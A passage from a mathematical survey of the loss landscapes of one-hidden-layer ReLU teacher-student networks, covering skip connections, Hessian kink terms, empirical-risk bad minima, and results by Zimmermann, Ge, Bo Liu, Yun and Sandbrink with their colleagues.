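A linear skip connection adds a trainable linear function b·x to the student's output. It makes reversed neurons harmless, because

[z]₊ = [−z]₊ + z

A student that has −v₁ in place of v₁ can therefore match the teacher exactly by adding v₁·x through the skip. The other neurons no longer have to compensate for the reversed neuron, so nothing stops its weights from changing.

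With the best b, only the even part of the risk, L_even, remains. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that this removes every bad minimum under the following conditions:

- The teacher's weight vectors lie in a plane, and its output weights are positive. The teacher may have a skip of its own.
- The student is at least as wide as the teacher.
- The student's output weights at the minimum are zero or positive.

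The theorem holds for inputs of any dimension. It applies to the three-neuron teacher above, so a skip connection removes a bad minimum that remains however many neurons are added.

The first step of the proof shows that at any local minimum with non-negative output weights, every student neuron that contributes to the output lies in the span of the teacher's vectors. This holds with or without a skip connection, and the teacher's vectors do not have to lie in a plane. It agrees with the two-neuron case, where all critical points outside the teacher's plane were saddles.

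Within the plane, only the line through each weight vector matters, since L_even ignores signs. Suppose there is a bad minimum and, in the simplest case, no student line coincides with a teacher line. Let F now stand for its even version. F and its slope are zero at every student line. Between neighbouring student lines, F is negative if the gap contains a teacher line and zero otherwise. The second derivative of F is continuous, so it cannot be negative on one side of a student line and zero on the other. Therefore, either every gap contains a teacher line or none does, and Zimmermann and colleagues rule out the second.

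It follows that there are at least as many teacher lines as student lines, and that F curves downward at every student line. Two student neurons on the same line could then lower the risk by moving apart, as in neuron splitting. At a minimum of the risk, all the student's neurons must therefore be on different lines, which is impossible if the student is wider than the teacher. If the widths are equal, student and teacher lines alternate around the circle. For this case, Zimmermann and colleagues construct a direction of descent in which all the student's neurons rotate the same way while their output weights adjust. They found the calculation that confirms the descent through an AI-assisted proof search but could not turn it into a readable argument, so the full version exists only in Lean.

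The teacher's output weights must be positive. Zimmermann and colleagues describe a planar teacher with five neurons, two of which have negative output weights. This teacher's output is uncorrelated with that of any neuron within 30 degrees of a certain direction. If a student's neurons all point into that range and have output weight zero, no small change lowers the risk. They state this for one student neuron, but the argument works for any number, with or without a skip connection.

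It is not known whether the teacher has to be planar. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the theorem holds for teachers of any dimension, with the other conditions unchanged. That would cover perpendicular teachers with three or more neurons, including Safran and Shamir's original examples, which the proven theorem does not cover. The confinement step already works in every dimension, but the argument about gaps depends on the order of lines around a circle, and lines in higher dimensions have no such order.

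### An objective without bad minima

Ge and colleagues kept the student at the teacher's width and replaced the squared loss. They started from the tensor form of the risk. When the teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular, the fourth-order tensor determines each one, but the lower-order tensors may not.

They first tried a student whose activation function keeps only the second- and fourth-order Hermite terms of the ReLU. Stochastic gradient descent then recovered the teacher in experiments, but they could not prove that it always would. They therefore designed an objective they could analyse. With teacher vectors vᵢ, teacher output weights aᵢ* and student vectors wⱼ, it is

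G = A Σᵢ aᵢ* Σ_{j≠l} (vᵢ·wⱼ)² (vᵢ·wₗ)² − B Σᵢ aᵢ* Σⱼ (vᵢ·wⱼ)⁴ + λ Σⱼ (|wⱼ|² − 1)²

where A, B and λ are positive constants, B is small compared with A, and λ is large. The first term penalizes two student neurons for overlapping with the same teacher vector. The second rewards a student neuron for concentrating on one teacher vector, and the third keeps the lengths close to 1. The first term alone is not enough. When the largest teacher output weight is more than twice the smallest, Ge and colleagues found bad minima in which a student neuron mixes several teacher vectors.

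Nobody who trains a network knows the teacher's vectors, but G can still be estimated from examples. With Gaussian inputs and a unit vector w,

E[ y h₄(w·x) ] = c₄ Σᵢ aᵢ* (vᵢ·w)⁴

where y is the label, h₄ the fourth Hermite polynomial and c₄ the ReLU's coefficient for it. The left side is an average over labelled examples. A similar polynomial gives the first term of G.

Ge and colleagues prove that every local minimum of G is global and every saddle is strict when the teacher has positive output weights and as many perpendicular unit vectors as there are input dimensions. At the minima, the student's vectors equal the teacher's up to order, sign and a slight change of length. The signs are undetermined because G contains only even powers, so reversing a neuron's vector leaves G unchanged. Stochastic gradient descent with fresh examples gets close to such a minimum in polynomial time, and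 a simple regression then recovers the signs and the output weights. With some extra work, the result extends to teachers whose vectors are linearly independent but not perpendicular, and to teachers with fewer neurons than input dimensions.

The definition of G assumes Gaussian inputs, whereas a skip connection can be added to a network regardless of the data. The polynomials isolate the fourth powers only because Hermite polynomials of different orders are uncorrelated under the normal distribution. With other inputs, the same averages generally include terms of other orders, and minimizing G may not recover the teacher.

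## What sampling does to the shape of the risk

Suppose the student trains on m Gaussian inputs x₁, …, xₘ instead of the whole distribution. A teacher still produces the labels yₛ, and the output weights stay fixed at 1. The empirical risk is then

L̂ = (1/2m) Σₛ ( Σᵢ [wᵢ·xₛ]₊ − yₛ )²

As m grows, the value and gradient of L̂ at any fixed weights approach those of the population risk, but the second derivatives do not. This difference changes which critical points are minima.

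### Activation cells

Each data point xₛ defines a hyperplane w·xₛ = 0 in a neuron's weight space. The neuron is active on xₛ when its weight vector w lies on one side of the hyperplane and inactive when w lies on the other. The m hyperplanes cut the space into cone-shaped regions called activation cells. Within a cell, the neuron is active on a fixed set of data points. For a student with several neurons, a cell consists of one such region per neuron.

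Within a cell, each [wᵢ·xₛ]₊ is either wᵢ·xₛ throughout or zero throughout. The student's output on every data point is therefore linear in the weights, so L̂ is a convex quadratic there. A convex function has no saddles, so any critical point inside a cell is a local minimum, though another cell may contain a lower point.

Bo Liu (2020), in *Understanding Global Loss Landscape of One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks Part 1*, illustrates this with one neuron and two data points, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with label 1. For w = (p, q) the risk is

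L̂ = ¼([p]₊ − 1)² + ¼([q]₊ − 1)²

and the four quadrants are the cells. Where p and q are both positive, the only minimum is (1, 1), with zero risk. Where only p is positive, every point with p = 1 is a minimum with risk 1/4, and the same holds with p and q exchanged. Where both are negative, the risk is 1/2 everywhere. A teacher with v = (1, 1) produces exactly these labels, so three of the four cells contain bad minima even though the data are realizable.

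If the student also trains its output weights, L̂ is no longer convex inside a cell. But it depends on each neuron only through the product of its output weight and weight vector, and it is convex in those products. Bo Liu uses this to prove that a local minimum inside a cell is still the lowest point of that cell. However, saddles can now occur. *Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) shows that, inside a cell, changing only the hidden weights or only the output weights never gives negative curvature, so negative curvature requires changing both at once.

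### The term that a sample drops

The population risk has saddles even with fixed output weights, as the two-neuron problem showed, yet the empirical risks that converge to it never curve downward inside a cell. The Hessian for a single student neuron w and a single teacher neuron v shows how this is possible.

The population gradient is the average of (w·x − [v·x]₊)x over the inputs with w·x > 0, counting all other inputs as zero. Moving w changes this average in two ways. First, w·x changes on the active inputs. This contributes the average of xxᵀ over the active half of the inputs, which is ½I, where I is the identity matrix. Second, some inputs switch between active and inactive. These inputs lie on the kink, where w·x = 0 and the student's error is −[v·x]₊. They contribute

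−E( δ(w·x) [v·x]₊ xxᵀ )

where the Dirac delta δ restricts the average to the kink, weighted by the probability density there.

To evaluate this term, note that w·x is normal with standard deviation |w|, so its density at zero is 1/(|w|√(2π)). On the kink, x is a standard normal vector in the hyperplane perpendicular to w. As before, n is the unit vector perpendicular to w on v's side, so v·x = |v| sin θ (n·x) on the kink. For a standard normal z, the mean of [z]₊ is 1/√(2π) and the mean of [z]₊z² is twice that, so the direction n counts double. With ŵ = w/|w|, the Hessian is

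∇²L(w) = ½I − (|v| sin θ / 2π|w|) (I − ŵŵᵀ + nnᵀ)

Safran and Shamir obtained the same formula by differentiating the explicit gradient. Inside a cell, the sample Hessian is (1/m) Σ xₛxₛᵀ, summed over the active points. It has no kink term, so no direction has negative curvature. It tends to ½I as m grows.

For |v| = 1, |w| = 0.2 and an angle of 90 degrees, the two compare as follows.

| Direction | Population curvature | Sample curvature as m grows |
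| --- | --- | --- |
| Along w | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Along v | 1/2 − 1/(0.2π) = −1.09 | 0.50 |
| Perpendicular to both | 1/2 − 1/(2π · 0.2) = −0.30 | 0.50 |

More data does not close these gaps. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk* that Mei and colleagues' results on the convergence of Hessians assume that the loss on each example is smooth, which rules out the ReLU.

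The kink term is largest for short student vectors and is zero when w points along v. More generally, it weights each input on the kink by the student's error, so it is zero wherever the risk is zero. The sample and population Hessians therefore agree in the limit at the global minima, but generally not at saddles or bad minima.

Negative curvature also occurs away from saddles. Jin and colleagues proved that the one-neuron population risk is non-convex even in a region around the teacher where the teacher is the only critical point. Their proof uses the line of points (v + te)/5, with |v| = 1 and e a unit vector perpendicular to v. At t = 0.6 the student has length 0.23 and is 31 degrees from the teacher, and the formula above gives a curvature of −0.016 along the line.

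*Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) describes a general version of this split. The Gauss–Newton part of a Hessian comes from the network output's first derivatives, and the remaining part comes from its second derivatives. Researchers often drop the second part, which for a ReLU student with fixed output weights is exactly the kink term. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) writes these second derivatives as Dirac deltas at the kinks. Standard automatic differentiation sets them to zero, so a Hessian computed that way leaves out the kink term however large the dataset is.

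### How kinks replace negative curvature

The empirical risk can still follow a surface that curves downward, because its slope drops suddenly at the boundaries between cells. Suppose w moves along a unit vector u and reaches the kink of a data point x with positive label y, where the student's output on x is zero and its error is −y. If the neuron becomes active on x, the point's contribution to the slope changes from zero to −y|u·x|/m. If the neuron becomes inactive, the contribution changes from y|u·x|/m to zero. In both cases the slope drops by y|u·x|/m, which creates a ridge in the surface at the kink.

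When w moves a short distance h from the earlier point with |w| = 0.2, in a direction perpendicular to both w and v, it crosses the kinks of about 0.80mh positively labelled points. Each crossing lowers the slope by 1/m on average. With m = 1,000 and h = 0.01, about eight crossings lower the slope by 0.008 in total, while the convex quadratic pieces between them raise it by 0.005. The slope therefore changes by −0.003 over a distance of 0.01, which matches the population curvature of −0.30.

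Data points with label zero leave no crease in the empirical risk, because the slope of their loss, ½[w·x]₊², is continuous. Jin and colleagues plot the empirical and population risks for one neuron in two dimensions. The empirical risk has sharp corners that the population risk lacks. Their labels include noise, so almost every data point leaves a crease.

With several student neurons, a crease can also form a valley, and a local minimum can lie in it. This happens when the other neurons' combined output already exceeds a data point's label at the kink where one neuron switches on for that point. The error there is positive, so the slope jumps up across the crease. Bo Liu gives necessary and sufficient conditions for minima of this kind.

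### Population saddles that become sample minima

Li and colleagues' two students coincide at a saddle on the bisector of perpendicular teacher vectors. The population risk falls from there when the students move apart sideways, one by u and the other by −u. In a sample, this motion doesn't change the output on any data point until a student crosses a kink, so L̂ is exactly flat along it inside the cell, and the negative curvature of the population risk comes entirely from the kinks.

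When m is large, the empirical risk has a bad local minimum close to this saddle. Both students are at s/2 there, where s is the single neuron that fits the dataset best. The neuron s cannot lie on the kink of a positively labelled point, because the surface has a ridge there. The two students are active on the same points as s, and their summed output equals that of s, so the gradient is zero for each of them. L̂ is convex near this point, so the point is a local minimum. It is bad as long as no single neuron fits all the data.

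The basin around this minimum is tiny, unlike that of a minimum of the population risk. In a given separating direction, the students typically reach the first kink after moving about 1.2/m each, or about 0.0001 for m = 10,000 data points. Beyond it, some data points activate one student but not the other, and the risk usually starts to fall as the students move further apart. So although the point is a local minimum, it still looks like a saddle at coarser scales.

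Neuron splitting is affected in the same way, because H(u), which determines whether splitting a neuron turns a minimum into a saddle, is also a kink term. On a finite dataset, splitting a neuron at a minimum inside a cell always produces another local minimum, so Safran and colleagues' theorem that splitting some neuron creates a saddle has no exact counterpart there. It can hold only at scales that span many kinks.

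### One neuron with noiseless labels

For a single neuron with noiseless labels yₛ = [v·xₛ]₊, sampling distorts the shape of the risk much less. At any local minimum w of the empirical risk, the student fits every active point exactly, meaning that w·xₛ = yₛ whenever w·xₛ > 0. The proof has three steps.

1. **No positively labelled point lies on the kink.** At a local minimum, the slope along any direction u and the slope along −u are both at least zero. In the sum of these two slopes, the contributions of all points off the kink cancel. What remains is −(1/m) Σ yₛ|u·xₛ|, summed over the points on the kink. This sum can be non-negative only if it is zero, and choosing u = xₛ for each of these points in turn shows that their labels are all zero.
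2. **The gradient is zero.** Points with label zero leave no crease, so L̂ is differentiable at w, and Σ (w·xₛ − yₛ)xₛ = 0, where the sum runs over the active points.
3. **Every term is non-negative.** Taking the inner product with w − v gives Σ (w·xₛ − yₛ)(w·xₛ − v·xₛ) = 0. If v·xₛ ≥ 0, the label is v·xₛ and the term is a square. If v·xₛ < 0, the label is zero and the term is w·xₛ(w·xₛ − v·xₛ), which is positive. Since the terms add up to zero, the second kind cannot occur and every square is zero.

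So w − v is perpendicular to every active point. If the active points span the whole space, then w = v, so at a bad minimum the active points, if any, do not span it. Conversely, any w that fits its active points and has no positively labelled point on its kink is a local minimum, because no small change lowers the loss on any data point. In Bo Liu's example, the line p = 1 has one active point, and the plateau has none.

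The sum in step 3 is non-negative at every w, not only at minima. Gradient flow on the sample therefore never moves away from the teacher. The argument fails for several neurons, because the error on a point depends on all of them and the terms can be negative.

The main idea is much older than the Gaussian literature. In *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, Auer, Herbster and Warmuth proved that if some v fits every label, the error never falls along any straight line away from v. Their theorem holds for any non-decreasing activation and any loss that does not fall as the output moves away from the label. They assume the loss is bounded, which the squared loss of a ReLU is not, but this part of their proof does not need that assumption. The many minima in their title come from data that no single neuron can fit.

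Auer and colleagues also conclude that every minimum has zero error. That conclusion requires the error to rise strictly, as it does for the logistic function. A ReLU is flat for negative arguments, so the error can level off above zero. On the line from (1, 1) through the origin in Bo Liu's example, the risk rises to 1/2 at the origin and stays there.

### How much data removes the bad minima

The proof makes no assumption about the inputs, but the number of bad minima depends on them. A neuron can be inactive on all the data only if all m points lie strictly on the same side of some hyperplane through the origin. Wendel calculated the probability of this in 1963. His calculation applies to Gaussian inputs because they meet the two conditions given in *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (2021): x and −x are equally likely, and any d of the points are linearly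 independent with probability one.

*From bocce to positivity* (2014) derives the probability that all m points lie in one half-space by counting activation cells. Once the line through the origin containing each point is fixed, a fair coin toss decides which side of the origin the point is on, so there are 2ᵐ equally likely outcomes. The points lie in one half-space exactly when some w has a positive inner product with all of them. Each outcome where this happens corresponds to exactly one cell, so the probability is the number of cells divided by 2ᵐ.

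To count the cells, add the hyperplanes one at a time. The m-th hyperplane splits every cell it passes through. The number of these cells equals the number of regions into which the earlier m − 1 hyperplanes cut the new one, which has dimension d − 1. Repeating this argument gives

number of cells = 2 Σ (m − 1 choose j), for j from 0 to d − 1

The probability of a common half-space is therefore the chance that m − 1 fair coin tosses give fewer than d heads. By symmetry, it is exactly one half at m = 2d. For d = 10 and m = 40, about 586 million of the 1.1 trillion possible sign patterns correspond to cells, so the probability is about 0.05%.

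A common half-space allows a neuron that is inactive on all the data, but a bad minimum can also have between 1 and d − 1 active points. The same kind of count gives the expected number of these. Choose a set of a points to be active. All of them need positive labels, which has probability 2⁻ᵃ. Matching the teacher on them fixes a of the student's d coordinates in a suitable basis. The other m − a points then define hyperplanes in the remaining d − a dimensions, and these no longer pass through a common point. They create Σ (m − a choose j) regions, for j from 0 to d − a. By the coin-toss argument, the probability that one region makes all these points inactive is this number divided by 2^(m−a). The expected number of minima is therefore

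2⁻ᵐ Σₐ (m choose a) Σⱼ (m − a choose j), for a from 1 to d − 1 and j from 0 to d − a

This slightly overcounts the bad minima, because it includes the rare case where the active points are the only ones with positive labels and the risk is zero. For d = 10 the results are:

| Data points m | Chance that all points lie in one half-space | Expected minima with 1 to 9 active points |
| --- | --- | --- |
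| 20 | 50% | 305 |
| 30 | 3.1% | 37 |
| 40 | 0.05% | 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.0005% | 0.01 |

A sample of 40 points has about one bad local minimum on average, although the half-space probability alone would suggest that 40 points are enough to avoid them. With 50 points, the chance of any bad minimum is at most about 1%. In high dimension, the expected number of bad minima grows exponentially with d when m is below about 4.4d and shrinks exponentially when m is above that. With enough data, the empirical risk for a single neuron with noiseless labels therefore has the teacher as its only local minimum, as the population risk does.

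This conclusion holds only for a neuron without a bias. A very negative bias creates a flat region for every finite dataset, however large m is.

A bad minimum can exist and still be hard to reach. For d = 10 and m = 40, a random starting vector is active on fewer than ten points with probability 0.03%, though gradient descent could still move into such a cell later. *Understanding Global Loss Landscape of One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks Part 2* (Bo Liu, 2020) estimates how often a cell contains its own minimum. For one-dimensional Gaussian inputs, the estimate is the chance that no data point falls between a neuron's current kink and the kink position that minimizes the cell's quadratic. If this gap covers 5% of the distribution and there are 100 data points, the chance is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

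Bo Liu also tested cells for the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. He found almost no bad minima in cells where some neurons were active, and gradient descent left the cells in which it started. But testing typical cells cannot rule out bad minima in other cells. In the one-neuron problem with d = 10 and m = 40, there is about one bad minimum among 586 million cells, and a random search would almost certainly miss it.

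## Bad minima that exist for almost every finite dataset

A large enough sample of noiseless labels removes every bad minimum for a single neuron without a bias, but no finite sample does this for a network with biases and trained output weights. Yun and colleagues prove that such a network has infinitely many bad minima on every dataset that a linear function cannot fit exactly, however the labels were generated. Their construction places the neurons' kinks outside the data, and experiments from 2026 show that ordinary training often moves them there.

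### The theorem for networks with biases

The network has trained output weights oᵢ, trained biases bᵢ and a trained output bias c:

f(x) = o₁[w₁·x + b₁]₊ + … + oₙ[wₙ·x + bₙ]₊ + c

The theorem has four conditions:

- The network has one output.
- It has at least two hidden neurons.
- The data points are all different.
- No linear function fits every label, even with a constant added.

Under these conditions the empirical risk has infinitely many bad local minima, each with the same risk as the least-squares linear fit. The theorem also holds for a leaky ReLU with slopes 1 and 1 + ε, however small ε is. Kawaguchi proved in 2016 that fully linear networks have no bad local minima, so an arbitrarily small nonlinearity is enough to create them.

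The proof first constructs a minimum. Let g be the least-squares linear fit, including its constant, and choose η low enough that g(x) − η is positive at every data point. Let the first neuron compute [g(x) − η]₊ with output weight 1, and set the output bias to η. Give every other neuron a zero weight vector, a positive bias and output weight zero. The first neuron is active on all the data and the others contribute nothing, so the network's output at each data point is g(x). After any small change to the weights and biases, every neuron is still active on every data point. The output on the data is therefore still linear, and no linear function has a lower risk than g. Multiplying the first neuron's weights and bias by any positive constant and dividing its output weight by the same constant gives another minimum, so there are infinitely many.

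For example, let the inputs be −1, 0 and 1, and let a teacher [x]₊ produce the labels 0, 0 and 1. The least-squares line is x/2 + 1/3. Its summed risk, ½ Σ (f(xₛ) − yₛ)², which is m times the empirical risk, is 1/12. The exact risk values below are also summed risks. With η = −1, the first neuron computes [x/2 + 4/3]₊. Its kink is at x = −8/3, to the left of all the data.

The second step shows that this minimum is bad by constructing better weights. Sort the data points by their predictions g(x) and split them into a lower and an upper group, with a threshold β between the two. Two neurons compute [g(x) − β + γ]₊ and [−g(x) + β + γ]₊, with output weights 1 and −1 and output bias β. For small γ, the first is active only on the upper group and the second only on the lower one. The output is then g(x) + γ on the upper group and g(x) − γ on the lower group. Let R be the sum of the errors g(x)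 − y over the lower group. The errors of a least-squares fit with a constant add up to zero, so the summed risk changes by

−2Rγ + mγ²/2

If R is not zero, a small γ with the same sign as R lowers the risk. In the example, splitting after the first point gives R = −1/6, and γ = −1/9 lowers the risk from 0.083 to 0.065. Sometimes R is zero for every possible split, because the errors cancel among points with equal predictions. In that case, Yun and colleagues first tilt g slightly to separate those points.

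The spare neuron gives a shorter proof of the same conclusion. Its output weight is zero, so we can move its kink anywhere without changing the risk. Because the data points are all different, we can pick a direction in which they have different positions and place the kink so that the neuron is active on only the first of them, then the first two, and so on. Unless all the errors are zero, the neuron's output is correlated with them for at least one of these placements, and a small output weight of the right sign then lowers the risk. In the example, [x − 1/2]₊ is active only at x = 1, where the line is too low by 1/6, so a small positive output weight lowers the risk.

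This argument also shows that the minima lie on a plateau. The spare neuron can move from the minimum to a point where the risk starts to fall, without raising the risk on the way. Gradient descent cannot follow this path, because the gradient is zero as long as every neuron is active on all the data. Yun and colleagues note that their minima are never strict, so their theorem is compatible with an earlier proof that a network with at least as many hidden neurons as data points has no strict bad minima.

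These minima have a much higher loss than those Safran and Shamir found in the population risk. On a large Gaussian sample with perpendicular teacher vectors of length 1, the least-squares linear fit explains about 73% of the variance of the teacher's output. A student at one of Yun and colleagues' minima therefore has a mean squared error of about 27% of that variance, compared with 1% to 2.5% for a student with one reversed neuron.

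### Why Gaussian inputs escape

The first step of the proof needs a bias large enough to keep a neuron active on every input. Such a bias exists for any finite dataset and for any bounded infinite set of inputs. Christof and Kowalczyk (2022), in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima*, prove the theorem for inputs that fill any closed and bounded set. Their version also covers networks of any depth with at least two neurons per layer, general differentiable losses, and most activation functions that have a straight segment. They derive the second step from the universal approximation theorem, which states that wide enough networks can approximate any continuous function, instead of constructing better weights by hand.

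Christof and Kowalczyk also show that, for a network with p parameters and d inputs, the set of bad minima has dimension at least p − d − 1, because d + 1 numbers are enough to fix a linear function and the remaining parameters are free. A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons has nine parameters, so the dimension is at least six. For activation functions with a constant segment, such as the ReLU, they prove a second theorem with no condition on the width. It shows that there are bad minima at which a whole layer is constant and the network outputs the constant that best fits the labels.

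So the population risk can also have these minima if the inputs are bounded. The theorem applies to inputs spread uniformly over a sphere and to a Gaussian distribution cut off at any radius, because both are bounded. Uniform inputs on a sphere are therefore interchangeable with Gaussian inputs only if the network has no biases.

Under the full Gaussian distribution, any neuron with a nonzero weight vector has some inputs on each side of its kink, however large its bias, so it is never exactly linear and the first step fails. (A neuron with a zero weight vector has no kink, but it only adds a constant.) But the inputs beyond a distant kink are so rare that they hardly affect the gradient. Their contribution shrinks roughly like e^(−k²/2), where k is the kink's distance from the origin. At k = 4, these inputs make up 0.003% of the distribution.

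More data therefore moves the minima outwards without removing them. Among 10,000 Gaussian points, the farthest along a given direction is typically about 3.9 from the origin, and among a million it is about 4.9. A neuron whose kink lies beyond that point is exactly linear on the sample, whereas the population risk at the same weights has a very small but nonzero gradient.

### Two neurons without biases

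Biases are not always necessary. Take the standard problem with two neurons, all output weights fixed at 1 and no biases. Let the teacher's vectors be the perpendicular unit vectors v₁ = (1, −1)/√2 and v₂ = (1, 1)/√2. Wu and colleagues proved that the population risk for such a teacher has no bad minima among student vectors of length 1, and Li and colleagues extended this to students of any length. Now replace the Gaussian distribution with the three points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2), and set both student vectors to

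w₁ = w₂ = (11, 5)/(12√2)

| Data point | Label | Student's output | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 2/√2 | 11/(6√2) | −1/(6√2) |
| (0, 1) | 1/√2 | 5/(6√2) | −1/(6√2) |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 1/√2 | 8/(6√2) | 2/(6√2) |

The squared errors add up to (1 + 1 + 4)/72 = 1/12, so the summed risk is 1/24. Both students are active on all three points, so the gradient for each is the sum of the data points weighted by their errors. Up to a factor of 1/(6√2), this is −(1, 0) − (0, 1) + 2(1/2, 1/2), which is zero.

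No nearby weights have lower risk, because the risk is convex inside an activation cell and neither student leaves its cell until it has moved at least 5/(12√2), or about 0.29. All weights closer than that have risk at least 1/24, while the teacher's weights have risk zero.

At the same weights, the population risk is about 0.130 and its gradient is not zero. Two identical students can be at a critical point of the population risk only if they lie on the line through the teacher's bisector, and these students point 24 degrees away from that line.

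A bad minimum still exists after small shifts of the three points, because the students are active on all three by a positive margin and the least-squares fit changes only slightly. Three Gaussian inputs therefore produce such a minimum with positive probability.

This minimum also lies on a plateau that leads to lower risk. If one student moves by u and the other by −u, their sum stays the same, so the risk does not change until one of them reaches a kink. Suppose w₂ becomes inactive on (0, 1) first. The output there is too low, and further movement of w₁ raises it without w₂ cancelling the change, so the risk falls. The new activation cell contains zero-risk settings, such as w₁ = (1/2, 1)/√2 and w₂ = (3/2, −1)/√2. With three data points, each student has to move about 0.29, or 41% of its own length, before the first kink, whereas with thousands of points the corresponding plateau near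 the population saddle is tiny, as the previous section showed.

### The three-point dataset of Yun and colleagues

Yun and colleagues use the same three inputs in a second theorem, with labels 0, 0 and 1, to show that bad minima do not depend on the linear pieces of the ReLU. Their network has two hidden neurons with trained biases and output weights. For the sigmoid, tanh, arctan, ELU and several other activation functions, some weights fit the labels exactly, but there is also a bad minimum with summed risk 1/3.

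The risks 1/3 and 1/24 both equal D²/3, the summed risk of the least-squares linear fit, where D is the third label minus the average of the first two. The formula applies because the third input is the midpoint of the other two, so a linear function's value there is the average of its values at the others. In Theorem 2, D = 1, and in the previous example, D = −1/(2√2). Adding a constant term would not improve either fit. Each input's coordinates add up to 1, so adding c to the output is the same as adding (c, c) to the weight vector.

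At the bad minimum, the network outputs 1/3 at all three points. With a smooth activation function, changing the weights makes the outputs at the two end points differ, which raises the risk, and bends the output at the midpoint up or down relative to the end points, which may lower the risk. The theorem's conditions on the first and second derivatives of the activation function ensure that the first effect outweighs the second. A ReLU has no curvature away from its kink, so only the first effect occurs. In Yun and colleagues' ReLU example, both weight vectors are (1/4, 1/4), both output weights are 2/3 and all biases are zero.

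Because no biases are involved, Yun and colleagues conclude that the two-neuron result of Wu and colleagues does not extend to the empirical risk and to weight vectors of other lengths. This dataset does not quite prove that, because the network that fits the labels 0, 0 and 1 exactly has output weights 1 and −2, whereas Wu and colleagues fix both at 1. With both fixed at 1, the student's output is a convex function of the input, so its value at the midpoint can't exceed the average of its values at the end points. The constant output 1/3 is then the best possible fit, and the minimum is global. The example with risk 1/24 does confirm Yun and colleagues' conclusion, because its teacher has the same form as the student.

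### Whether training reaches these minima

Without biases, a neuron can be active on the whole dataset only if all the inputs lie on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. This is very unlikely for Gaussian inputs when their number is much larger than 2d. In two dimensions, the probability is 75% for three points but only 0.004% for twenty. Inputs without negative coordinates, such as the brightness values of an image, always lie on one side of such a hyperplane, so this argument does not apply to them.

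The more general reply is that the theorem proves only that bad minima exist and doesn't show how often training reaches them. Safran and Shamir counted how often gradient descent ended at a bad minimum, but Yun and colleagues ran no training. At their minima, every neuron that contributes to the output has its kink outside the data. A standard random start places most kinks inside the data, so training would have to push them all out to reach such a minimum. Yun and colleagues also mention that the result may change if a regularizer restricts the weights.

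Bo Liu looked for bad minima inside activation cells. He drew random weights for all the hidden neurons, solved for the lowest point of the quadratic that gives the risk in their cell, and used linear programming to check whether that point lay inside the cell, since otherwise the cell contains no minimum. He drew the data from two overlapping Gaussian clusters and labeled them 1 and −1 instead of using a teacher. He tested 10 and 20 neurons on 2,000 points in three dimensions, and 50 neurons on 400 points in ten dimensions. For each network, he drew 100 sets of weights at each of five bias settings, from 20, where every neuron is active on every point, to −20, where no neuron is active on any point. He found no minima except at −20, where the risk is flat.

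One of these results conflicts with the theorem. At a bias of 20, all neurons are active on all points, and there is a minimum at the least-squares fit. A neuron with a positive output weight and a large bias can combine with one whose output weight is negative, so that their constants cancel and the linear fit remains. The sign condition in the test probably explains the conflict. The minima in this region form continuous families, and for such families Liu writes out the condition only for positive output weights. The least-squares predictions for labels of 1 and −1 include both positive and negative values. Neurons with positive output weights cannot produce negative predictions, so a test restricted to those weights would find no minimum.

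The results at the intermediate biases do not conflict with the theorem in this way. They suggest that a randomly chosen cell with both active and inactive neurons rarely contains a minimum. But Liu examined only minima inside cells and left those on the boundaries to future work. As in his image tests, random draws can also miss the regions that training reaches.

### Neurons that leave the data

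Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, trained student networks and classified the points where training stopped. They used 10,000 Gaussian inputs and trained 50 students per teacher, each from a different random initialization. The students had as many neurons as the teacher, and all their parameters were trainable, including biases and output weights. Each run followed gradient flow until it converged or ran out of time, and a second-order optimizer then refined the result. A run counted as successful if its final loss was below 10⁻¹⁸.

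The position of a neuron's kink along its weight vector is −b/|w|. Sandbrink and colleagues call a neuron out-of-bounds if all the data lie on one side of its kink. Such a neuron is either dead (inactive on every point) or linear (active on every point). They divide bad minima into out-of-bounds minima, where at least one neuron is out-of-bounds, and interior minima, where all kinks are inside the data but the student still does not match the teacher. The minima of Yun and colleagues are the extreme case of out-of-bounds minima, in which the entire network is linear on the data.

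A dead neuron gets no gradient, so it cannot become active again. A linear neuron still gets a gradient as long as the student's errors have a nonzero average or are correlated with the inputs. Whether this gradient moves the neuron's kink back towards the data depends on the sign of its output weight, and with the wrong sign the neuron stays linear on the data.

They compared three kinds of teacher:

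- **Maximally dissimilar:** the weight vectors point in directions as different as possible, and half the output weights are 1 and half −1.
- **Standard:** the weight vectors are random, with random output weights and no biases.
- **Minimally dissimilar:** the weight vectors all lie within 22.5 degrees of a common direction, the biases are evenly spaced, and all output weights are 1.

The table gives the share of 1,500 ReLU runs per setting that reached the global minimum.

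| Neurons | Input dimensions | Maximally dissimilar | Standard | Minimally dissimilar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 72% | 67% | 52% |
| 4 | 2 | 65% | 48% | 31% |
| 8 | 2 | 50% | 27% | 8% |
| 4 | 4 | 81% | 74% | 54% |
| 4 | 8 | 82% | 79% | 63% |

Even with two neurons, between 28% and 48% of runs failed, whereas Safran and Shamir found no bad minima below six neurons. The finite sample may not be the only reason for the difference, because Safran and Shamir also used perpendicular teacher vectors, no biases and fixed output weights. Sandbrink and colleagues also tried 16 neurons, but only about a fifth of those runs finished. They included every saved run without checking for convergence, so some of the failures may be runs that had not converged.

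The type of failure depended mainly on the signs of the teacher's output weights. Students often ended with out-of-bounds neurons when all the weights had the same sign, while interior minima were more common when the signs were mixed. Spreading out the teacher's directions or mixing the signs, but not both, improved the success rate only slightly over minimally dissimilar teachers.

To explain the failures, Sandbrink and colleagues compared training on 10,000 points with an analysis of infinite Gaussian data. For a single neuron with a bias, the infinite-data surface has no bad minima. If the student starts at a large angle to the teacher, its kink moves far out before coming back. With a finite sample, the kink can pass the last data point and never return. In the experiments, students that started too far from the teacher's direction turned away from it and left the data.

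For two neurons without biases, the infinite-data analysis gave the following results:

- If the teacher's output weights have the same sign, every simulated run reached the global minimum, at all 16 tested angles between the teacher's vectors. This agrees with the two-neuron population theorem.
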